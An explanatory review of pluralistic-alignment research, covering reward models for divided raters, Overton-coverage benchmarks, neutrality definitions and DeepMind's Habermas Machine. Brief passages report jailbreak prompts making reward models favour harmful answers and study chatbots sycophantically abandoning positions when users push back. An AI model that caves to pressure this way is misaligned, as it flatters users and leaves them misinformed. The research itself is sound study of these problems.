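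A single 60/40 split cannot determine the spread, because many combinations of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ produce 60%. Estimating the spread requires comparisons among many answers. An answer that everyone finds mediocre loses to good answers and beats bad ones, whereas an answer that divides people beats some good answers and loses to some bad ones. The model can account for the second pattern only by giving the answer a wide spread.

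Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model did not receive this information. To measure the effect of this omission, the researchers calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between the answers' average rewards rather than from the spread of rewards for each answer. With the first version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The low combined figure shows that the raters were applying conflicting standards.

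The same conflict helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, because the harmful answer is often the more "helpful" one. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Training on harmlessness data alone reduced this to 3.7%, but the resulting model judged helpfulness no better than chance.

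Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each answer by the low end of its predicted reward range, the value that the reward had only a 1% chance of falling below. This reduced the rate to 13.4% with the version that uses levels and 20.3% with the other. Accuracy on helpfulness was about 66% for both, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. These figures describe how reward models scored existing answers. The researchers did not measure how often a chatbot trained with these rewards would give harmful answers.

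The predicted spread shows developers which answers are contested, but not who objects to them or why. In this test, the two sides were two sets of instructions, not people with different values. Carelessness and misunderstanding can also widen the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers read the contested answers themselves.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group of raters its own reward model. They first proved that a single reward model must misrepresent a distinctive group. Let $\phi$ be the parameters of the shared reward model and $\phi_u$ the parameters that would fit group $u$. Then

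$$\lVert \phi - \phi_u \rVert \geq \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the raters, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features from which the model calculates rewards. If two groups are equally distinctive, the minimum error for a group with 10% of the raters is nine times that for a group with 90%. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar limit for the language model trained on the shared reward. Both results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

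Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the developer chooses the number of groups, and the method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The second stage follows a max-min rule: the language model produces answers, the method finds the group with the lowest average reward, and training adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward. If the training works perfectly and the group rewards are correct, no other model could give its worst-off group a higher reward, after allowing for the penalty for departing from the original model.

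The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result applies to averaging preferences into one reward. Their method changes which groups lose out and by how much, but it also produces one language model for everyone, so some groups will still be served less well than they would be by a model of their own.

It is also difficult to identify the group with the lowest reward, because comparisons determine only the gaps between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model would change none of its predictions, but could change which group appears worst off. Someone therefore has to choose a common starting point for the groups. The rule also doesn't account for group size, so a very small group with unusual preferences could determine what everyone else gets.

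In a small experiment, 80% of the simulated raters preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the max-min model's reviews were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate raters with opposing preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. The method sorted the simulated raters into the correct groups after four rounds.

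Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. On three pairs of opposing preferences, the max-min model's win rate with the minority was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the 10-to-1 data. It was only 2 to 8 points higher than that of a single-reward model trained on equal amounts of data from both groups, so some of the benefit could come from balancing the data.

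### Rewards that match the split

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to preserve the split among raters. They train a set of weighted reward models so that the weighted share scoring answer A above answer B matches the share of raters who prefer A. If 60% of raters prefer A and there are ten equally weighted reward models, six should score A higher. They call such a set *pairwise calibrated* and measure a set's error by averaging $(\hat{p} - p)^2$ over pairs of answers, where $\hat{p}$ is the weighted share of reward models that score one answer higher and $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it.

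A small set of reward models can approximate the share of raters who prefer each response in a pair. This can be proved by drawing $k$ raters at random and giving each a reward model that reproduces their preferences exactly. If a share $p$ of all raters prefers the first response, the expected squared error in the estimated share is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 raters it is at most 0.01, a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, no matter how large the population is. The proof shows only that such a set exists. Finding a set that matches the true shares exactly is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), even when those shares are known.

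Their practical method therefore adds one reward model at a time. It trains each new model on the errors the existing set still makes, then recalculates all the weights. Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets, three with human raters and one with automatic scores in place of raters. Two to four reward models were enough to beat the lowest error any single reward could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

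That comparison favors the new method. It counts a single reward as predicting that everyone prefers whichever answer scores higher, so on a 60/40 split even the best single reward is off by 40 points. But a Bradley–Terry model also converts the gap between two scores into a probability, and a gap of 0.41 gives about 60%. Halpern and colleagues justify using only the order of the scores on the grounds that it largely determines how a language model trained on the reward behaves.

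Calibration does not recover real people's perspectives. The method uses no information about which rater made which choice, and many different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose half the raters prefer religious advice on grief and half prefer strict advice on parenting. These could be the same people, or every rater could hold exactly one of the two preferences. A calibrated set might contain a reward model that combines the two preferences even if no rater does. A set calibrated on pairs may also give the wrong share of people who would rank an answer first among three or more.

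Halpern and colleagues also proved that calibration worsens only to a limited extent when reward models that disagree with the population unusually often are removed. They see removing these models as a way to exclude extreme views. But frequent disagreement is a poor test of whether a view is harmful, and perspectivists want to protect harmless unpopular views.

A developer could use the set of reward models to train several language models, then show users all their answers (Overton pluralism), let each user pick a model (steerable pluralism), or choose a model at random according to the weights (distributional pluralism). Halpern and colleagues had each reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they didn't train the language models.

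### Answers that raters never see

None of these methods can learn a preference that raters had no chance to express. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If raters can choose only among secular replies, their choices don't show who would have preferred a religious one.

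To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three of the answers were hand-picked, with one balanced and two leaning towards opposite values, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's default answer. The main analysis used two contrasts from research on the World Values Survey: secular and rational values versus traditional ones, and self-expression versus "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security.

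People's scores centred on the balanced answers but varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues ran 21 language models on the same requests. In English, almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. This figure is rough because each person's scores are based on only about 14 requests across the two contrasts, so some of the variation among people is chance. Each model answered all the requests.

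The usual way to produce candidate answers is to run a model several times with some randomness. Only 15% of four-answer sets made this way included a traditional answer, and only 30% included one that favoured survival values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60% and 53%, even though the prompt did not name the values.

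The narrow range of answers affects even PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024 to widen the pool of raters. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people in PRISM, with first-round answers from 21 models. They tried to train models towards each of the four values using these answers. With the three methods that adjust the model itself, the trained model beat the original only about half the time. When trained on answers written to be diverse, it won about 70% to 90% of the time.

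In these experiments GPT-4o, not PRISM's human raters, chose the answer that best fitted each value, and it also judged the trained models. The results are therefore good evidence that a dataset's candidate answers limit what a model can learn from it, but they don't show that people with traditional values would prefer the new models.

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, the dataset has at least ten raters each, as pairwise calibration requires, so it can show how people divide over the same answers. PRISM can't show this because it has only one rater per prompt. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so researchers could test whether a model has identified people's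 reasons. The dataset is still limited to the range of views that one model generated, because raters could choose only among its answers.

### Does keeping disagreement make models less toxic?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers keep raters' disagreements in the training data. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. About three raters scored each answer on toxicity and four other qualities, using five-point scales. Raters gave different scores about 85% of the time.

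The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small "uncensored" models, which lack the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
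| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did ($0.242 / 0.158 \approx 1.53$). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority views.

Differences in the amount of training data could also explain the results. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 training examples, about three times the 1,761 from majority voting, and the unanimous set has only about 260 answers. Ali and colleagues equalised the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but do not report doing so for this comparison.

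The amount of data can't fully explain the improvement, because averaging performed almost as well as keeping every rater's judgment, even though it produces only one label per answer, as majority voting does. Averaging also erases the disagreement, so most of the improvement didn't require preserving individual judgments.

Majority voting may have done badly because three raters using a five-point scale will often give three different scores, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. In those cases the "majority" was one rater's score, which may be why the result is so close to that of using a single rater. A vote among ten people, or on a yes-or-no question, could do much better.

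Lower toxicity is also a different goal from representing the raters. GPT-4o-mini applied one standard to every answer, and nobody asked the dissenting raters whether the new models suited them better. The comparison of demographic groups is more relevant to this question. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, compared with a difference of 0.084 between keeping every rating and majority voting, so in this experiment the way the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

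### Examples that fit together

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have learned about a wide range of values but express only some of them by default. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) offers evidence for this from a method that needs no human ratings. The method uses a language model without preference training to infer how a particular group, such as people in Turkey, would answer a set of questions. It starts with random answers and repeatedly changes them, searching for the set in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others. A chat model then receives these answers as examples in its prompt and predicts the group's views on new questions.

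With these examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time on GlobalOpinionQA, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey results. On OpinionQA, with American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Mahbub and colleagues also made sets of examples that were equally accurate but less consistent with one another. With these, the model scored about eight points lower on both surveys, and on GlobalOpinionQA it did no better than with no examples. A model apparently uses examples to infer an overall outlook, so inconsistent answers help little even if most are correct.

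The method greatly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and worsened predictions for Brazil. For the three countries with the lowest scores, Mahbub and colleagues replaced four of the model's answers with real survey results, choosing the questions on which it was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33 percentage points to 70%. When they chose the four questions at random, it reached 42%. Part of the improvement could be chance, because they used one random seed and selected the countries for their low scores.

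This method changes the prompt, not the model's training, so it does not repair a reward model that has averaged people's preferences. It can help a developer supply a perspective that raters never had the chance to choose, but a consistent set of answers may oversimplify real people's views. The method significantly improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, who may have less of a shared outlook.

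## Chatbots on contested questions: how many viewpoints an answer covers

Preference training tends to make a chatbot's repeated answers to a question more alike, but it can also make each answer broader. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. The base model usually took one side, while the chat version presented both sides much more often. The chat version's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and a single one covered most of the useful points in five of the base model's answers. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism.

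GPT-4 classified these answers as "yes", "no" or "both". A "both" answer may still leave out views, because people who say yes can have different reasons. Those people are the best judges of whether an answer describes their reasons accurately.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, therefore asked them. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses 60 questions, of which 15 concern American politics and 45 concern subjects such as work, religion and family. They recruited 1,208 people who were representative of the United States by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three questions, and for each one

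1. wrote a short statement of their own view,
2. read eight models' answers and rated from 1 to 5 how well each represented that view, and
3. voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm adapted from Polis then grouped people who had voted alike into clusters, each of which counts as one viewpoint. The number of clusters varies by question because the algorithm uses whichever number separates the voters best. Participants approved of statements from their own cluster 85% of the time and from other clusters 49% of the time, so the clusters reflect real differences, with some overlap.

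An answer covers a cluster if the members' average rating is at least 4, meaning "mostly represented". Its coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of clusters with an average rating of at least 4}}{\text{number of clusters}}$$

and a model's score is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts the people in the covered clusters instead of the clusters.

One question asked whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate this question with three clusters, but their full results list a fourth, which contained one person, judging by the published percentages.

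| Viewpoint | People | o4-mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate strictly | 49 | covered | – |
| Let companies emit | 8 | – | – |
| Regulate, but balance the economic impact | 3 | – | covered |
| Fourth cluster | 1 | – | – |

OpenAI's o4-mini argued for strict rules, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach". Each covered one of the four clusters, so both score 0.25. On the weighted version, o4-mini scores $49/61 \approx 0.80$ and Llama 4 Maverick scores $3/61 \approx 0.05$.

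The unweighted score gives the fourth cluster, which has one member, the same weight as the cluster of 49 people who want strict rules. This follows from Overton pluralism, in which a view's popularity does not matter once it falls inside the window, but it means a few people can change the scores a lot. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm divided them into as many as 19 clusters. On gay conversion therapy, o4-mini covered five of 13 viewpoints and Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two. The clusters o4-mini covered contained 86.9% of the participants and those Claude covered contained 82.0%, a difference of about three people.

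The average can also be low when most people feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented. But if five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the average is 3.4 and the cluster counts as missed, even though three of them feel fully represented.

### What the models scored

The eight models date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Adjusted for question difficulty, their scores ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, with an average of 0.39. Only Gemma differed significantly from the average.

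A model that covered exactly one cluster on every question would score 0.169, so the models typically covered more than one view. They did less well at satisfying the largest group. Covering only the largest cluster each time would score 0.524 on the weighted version, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, at 0.530. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it. The threshold probably makes large clusters even harder to cover, since an answer must satisfy most members of a cluster of 49 but only one person in a cluster of one.

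For 31% of the viewpoints, none of the eight models gave an answer that reached the threshold. This is stronger evidence of missing views than any single model's score, because eight answers together have far more room for different viewpoints than one answer.

The results also depended on the subject. The model o4-mini scored highest on the political questions, at 0.358, but significantly below average on the others. DeepSeek V3 did the opposite, scoring 0.219 on politics and 0.492 on the rest. A developer who tested only political questions would have picked the wrong model for questions about family life.

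### Replacing the participants with a model

Surveys like this are slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could stand in for the participants. For the 15 political questions only, they gave the model a participant's written statement and ratings of seven answers, and it predicted the participant's rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other seven ratings.

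They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between models' scores from human ratings and scores that use Gemini's predictions, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. This figure overstates how well Gemini can substitute for people. It is an average of eight comparisons, and in each one Gemini's predictions replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models. If we rank all eight by Gemini's predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh with people and first with Gemini. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

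Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the automated version to score three models from the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of any model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had overrated Claude's coverage by 0.10. If it underrated Gemini 3 Pro's coverage by the same amount, correcting the error would move Gemini 3 Pro from last place to the middle. None of these runs includes the leading models of late 2026.

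PLURALEVAL, the benchmark in Mundada, Surana and colleagues' *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, takes its viewpoints from real online discussions. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), it extracts individual opinions from a discussion and groups them, and a model then judges which groups an answer expresses. Nobody asks the people in the discussion whether they feel represented. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against human assessments, particularly for perspectives less familiar to the judge, which are also the ones an answer is most likely to get wrong.

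### Two ways to widen an answer

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses several models to cover a range of viewpoints. Developers further train small models, each on text that reflects a particular community or outlook. When a user asks a question, each small model generates a comment, and a larger model merges the comments into one answer. Developers can add a community by training another small model, without retraining the rest. However, every question requires running several models, and the larger model can lose or distort a comment when merging.

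Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead train a single model to cover more views. They turn the entries in ValuePrism, the collection of machine-written values, rights and duties, into a list of reference perspectives for each situation. The model learns to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. It writes a group of answers for each situation, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

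In simplified form (the actual rewards rise in steps), the reward is

$$R = 1.5\,c + 0.3\,u + f$$

where $c$ is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches, $u$ is the share of the answer's own perspectives that are distinct, and $f$ is a small bonus for following the format. Suppose there are eight reference perspectives, and an answer lists six perspectives, of which four match a reference and two are near-duplicates of each other. Then $c = 4/8$ and $u = 5/6$, and the reward is $0.75 + 0.25 = 1.00$ plus the bonus.

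A program matches sentences to references by similarity of meaning. At first it often matched several sentences to the same reference, because sentences about one situation share many words. Fu and colleagues therefore allow each reference only one match. Removing this rule lowered one small model's result from 54.6 to 39.4 on situations with five references.

The reward for distinctness also prevents the model from padding its answers to gain reward. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the answers kept getting longer during training but covered no more of the references. When they gave distinctness as much weight as coverage, the answers covered less of them.

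Fu and colleagues tested the systems on ValuePrism situations they had held back. A separate model estimated how strongly each answer implied each reference perspective, with a maximum score of 100. They also used an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They explicitly asked the untrained models in the table for several perspectives.

| System | ValuePrism test | Adjusted OvertonBench |
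|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved an open model with 8 billion parameters on both tests, and the model needed no special request. Modular Pluralism beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on both tests, but on OvertonBench it did worse than GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that had only been asked for several perspectives. Fu and colleagues built this version of Modular Pluralism to compare with their own method and based its community models on the older Mistral 7B, so a version with newer models might do better.

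The difference between the columns matters more. The trained model beat GPT-5.4 by eight points on the ValuePrism test but finished slightly behind it on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from participants. Fu and colleagues call their references "human reference perspectives", although people had only reviewed ValuePrism's entries, and another model wrote extra ones for situations with fewer than five. The trained model therefore seems to have learned partly to imitate ValuePrism's lists. Nobody has yet asked people whether its answers represent them.

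### Coverage, neutrality and accuracy

Wu and Bodhwani's warning that coverage needs a matching check on validity applies to both OvertonBench and the training method. If the answer in the example above included a seventh perspective that nobody holds, the share of matched references would stay at 4/8, but the share of distinct perspectives would rise from 5/6 to 6/7, raising the reward from 1.00 to about 1.01. OvertonBench also does not penalize invented views unless they make participants feel less well represented.

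Companies often aim for neutrality instead of coverage. Meta, as quoted by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, wants a Llama that "doesn't favor some views over others" and reports that Llama 4 shows a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3. Yet Llama 4 Maverick covered no more viewpoints than Llama 3.3 (0.384 compared with 0.397). Llama 4's answer to the carbon question suggests why. It called for a balanced approach, which sounds neutral but was one of the positions in the dispute, held by only three people.

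Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage for seven of the models with ratings of political slant from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, who had asked Americans which way answers to the same political questions leaned. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models, this correlation could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence of a trade-off. Coverage and neutrality are still different aims, because an answer can avoid offending anyone by leaving out everything people disagree about.

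*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a model's answer on a controversial topic should have the approval of the same percentage of people on every side, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they would say it fairly includes their perspective. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval* and compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. To apply it, a developer would survey each side about several candidate answers.

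Suppose that 80% of one side and 60% of the other approve of answer A, while 55% of each side approve of answer B. If approval must be equal on both sides, B wins, even though A has more support on each. If the aim is to maximize approval on the less approving side (a max-min rule), A wins. Stray's wording allows both readings, so a developer would have to choose between them. The developer must also decide what the sides are, which is difficult when participants on a single question fall into 19 clusters.

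Stray also considers the simpler proposal that a chatbot should never change anyone's political views. In an experiment by Potter and colleagues in early 2024, conversations with several models made people of every political orientation more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until this effect disappeared, but the model would learn to stop people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good arguments or lying. Stray therefore accepts persuasion by better facts and arguments, but objects to persuasion that manipulates people or leaves out perspectives.

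This matters most where the facts are settled. An answer that gave equal weight to both sides on whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark would misrepresent the evidence. Maximum equal approval doesn't necessarily require equal weight, because survey respondents judge whether the answer fairly includes a perspective, not whether the answer agrees with it. A creationist could approve of an answer that explained the belief accurately and gave the evidence against it. But many people may feel fairly treated only when an answer makes their belief seem plausible, in which case the rule would favour answers that exaggerate the doubt. Stray concedes that the procedure won't always give an ideal result and offers it as a default for when nobody knows anything more specific.

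OvertonBench mostly avoids this difficulty by using questions about values instead of facts. It still departs from the original definition of the Overton window, which includes only reasonable answers, because it counts any cluster of participants as a viewpoint without checking whether that viewpoint is reasonable.

### Keeping viewpoints apart

To cover several views, a model has to recognise when two statements express the same view in different words. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSPECTRA* with 762 short opinions on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion five times in the style of Reddit comments. They then gave 12 models and some human volunteers three tasks: count the distinct opinions in a passage made of several rewritten comments, match a comment to the original opinion, and say which side a mixed passage favoured overall.

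| | Best model | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 36.2% | 29.2% | 44.0% |
| Correct match | 85.4% | 74.8% | 90.6% |
| Correct overall side | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.6% |

When counting opinions, the models most often erred by finding too many. On the 47 passages that no model counted correctly, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high. One passage contained eight comments but only four opinions, and four of the comments said in different ways that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. When models judged which side a passage favoured, concessions often misled them. A comment might admit that cannabis has health risks before arguing for legalising it, and models would treat it as opposing legalisation.

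People got the exact count right less than half the time, which suggests that the task itself is unclear. In one comment, GPT-4o expanded the opinion that trophy hunting helps conservation by adding that it brings money to local communities, which is a separate opinion on Kialo. A model that finds two opinions in that comment is marked wrong even though it read the comment correctly. The matching task gives clearer evidence. Most models identified the right side of the debate much more often than the right opinion, so they mixed up reasons on the same side more often than they mixed up the sides. The models are old, with GPT-4o and Qwen3 among the most recent, so these results are weak evidence of what models could do by late 2026.

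### When the user pushes back

OvertonBench scores one answer to one question, but users can reply. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a model can appear pluralistic across all its users while agreeing with each of them individually. If a model agrees with one user who favours strict gun laws and another who opposes them, its answers together contain both views, but neither user has met any disagreement.

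In one example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model responds with a warning that the money needs to stay safe and available. The user calls this too cautious and asks for confirmation without offering a new argument, and the model then responds that going ahead makes sense. The two responses together contain both views, but the user ends up with only their original one.

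Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 exchanges on health, money, politics, work and other subjects. In each, the user made a claim and then insisted on a stronger version without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2% of the exchanges, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a sample of 100. Three independent coders judged that 49.1% of Claude's changes of position, and 62.3% of GPT-4o's, were simply giving in. Both models held their ground best on claims that could be checked against facts, and worst on personal and professional matters, where the dispute was mostly about values.

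Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their study as an illustration, and some details suggest that it exaggerates the problem. They designed a third of the user's claims to be broadly correct, and moving towards a correct claim is not always a fault. They also told the coders to count a model's change of position as giving in whenever the reason for it was unclear.

Their summary measure, the Pluralistic Repair Score, is less reliable than these percentages. For each exchange it multiplies three numbers:

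$$\text{score} = S \times G \times R$$

$S$ is 1 if the model's second answer makes clear that its view is only one of several, and $G$ is 1 if the answer names a conflicting view or conflicting evidence. Each is 0 otherwise. $R$ is 1 if the model justifies holding firm or changes its mind for a good reason, 0.5 if its reasons are mixed, and 0 if it gives in. Because $S$ is 0 for any answer that doesn't mention the limits of its view, the average score cannot exceed the share of answers that do. Claude's share was 11.6%, but its reported average score is 0.21, so the formula or one of the figures must be wrong.

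A developer could add a second round to OvertonBench, in which the user objects without giving a reason, and ask participants again whether the chatbot's new answer represents them. Responses from participants whose view the user rejected would show how much coverage remains after the objection.

### Whether the range of claims is growing

If many people get their information from the same few models, the range of ideas in circulation could shrink even if each answer covers several views. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much the claims in models' answers vary. They sent 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. One program split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and another grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

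If $p_i$ is the share of claims that fall into group $i$, the diversity of a model's answers on a topic is

$$D = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

A model that makes four different claims equally often has a diversity of 4. If one claim accounts for 70% of the total and the other three for 10% each, the diversity is about 2.6. A claim that a model rarely makes therefore adds little to its diversity.

Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 and Gemma 3 gained the most over their predecessors. But the top 40 Google results for each topic were at least 18.7% more diverse than the answers of GPT-5, the most diverse model. Letting models read search results before answering made their claims more varied. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same material.

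A set of claims can be varied without covering a wide range of viewpoints. Ten facts about the Berlin Wall add to the diversity of claims even if nobody disputes them, and so does a false claim. The comparison with Google also assumes that someone reads 40 pages, but most searchers read far fewer. The comparison still shows that the models leave out material that is easy to find.

To see whose accounts the models repeat, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' English answers on topics from eight countries with the Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. When the two articles differ on a country's history, someone who asks in English will probably get the English version, with no indication that there is another.

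## The Habermas Machine: one statement for a divided group

A chatbot can set out several views and leave the reader to choose, but a committee that has to send the government one recommendation cannot. Usually someone drafts a text, listens to the objections and redrafts it. Google DeepMind trained a system to do this drafting, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate, who on their reading held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

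The machine acts as a caucus mediator, who hears each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to one another.

### From private opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph giving their position and, usually, their reasons. The average length was 65 words.
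2. The machine drafts several statements on the group's behalf. The members rank them, and a vote count picks a winner.
3. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
4. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members rank these too.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

The Habermas Machine uses a simulated election to choose each draft that the group sees. One language model writes 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank them, based on that member's opinion and, later, their critique. The machine combines the predicted rankings, shows the group the winner, and repeats the process to produce more drafts.

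The second model is a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, but its input includes the member's own words as well as the candidate statement. The same statement therefore gets different scores for two members with opposite opinions. This preserves their disagreement until the vote, whereas an ordinary reward model averages it away. Jury learning also predicts individual judgments before combining them, but it relies on a history of ratings, while the Habermas Machine needs only a paragraph from each member.

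Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings.

### Counting the predicted votes

To combine the rankings, the machine uses the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that starts by comparing the candidates in pairs. A statement that beats every other one head to head wins. Sometimes there is no such statement, because majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose a group of seven ranks three statements:

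- three members rank them A, B, C;
- two rank them B, C, A;
- two rank them C, A, B.

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method handles this by looking at chains of victories, and treats a chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. If $d(X,Y)$ is the number of members who prefer X to Y, the strongest chain from X to Y has strength

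$$p(X,Y) = \max_{\text{chains from } X \text{ to } Y} \; \min_{\text{links in the chain}} d$$

and X ranks above Y if $p(X,Y) > p(Y,X)$. In the example, A beats B directly with strength 5. The chain back from B to A runs through C and has strength 4, the smaller of 5 and 4, so A ranks above B. A also reaches C through B with strength 5, while C beats A with only 4. A therefore wins.

Sixteen candidate statements from one model are likely to include near-copies, so Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that near-copies could not distort. Suppose three of five members want a compromise that appears in two wordings, and the other two want a rival statement. If the group counted only first choices, the three might split 2 to 1 between the wordings, and the more popular wording would only tie with the rival. Under the Schulze method, each wording beats the rival 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

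The Schulze method also follows majorities more closely than a Borda count, which can reject an option that most people rank first. If three members of a group of five share a favourite statement, the Schulze method picks it however much the other two dislike it.

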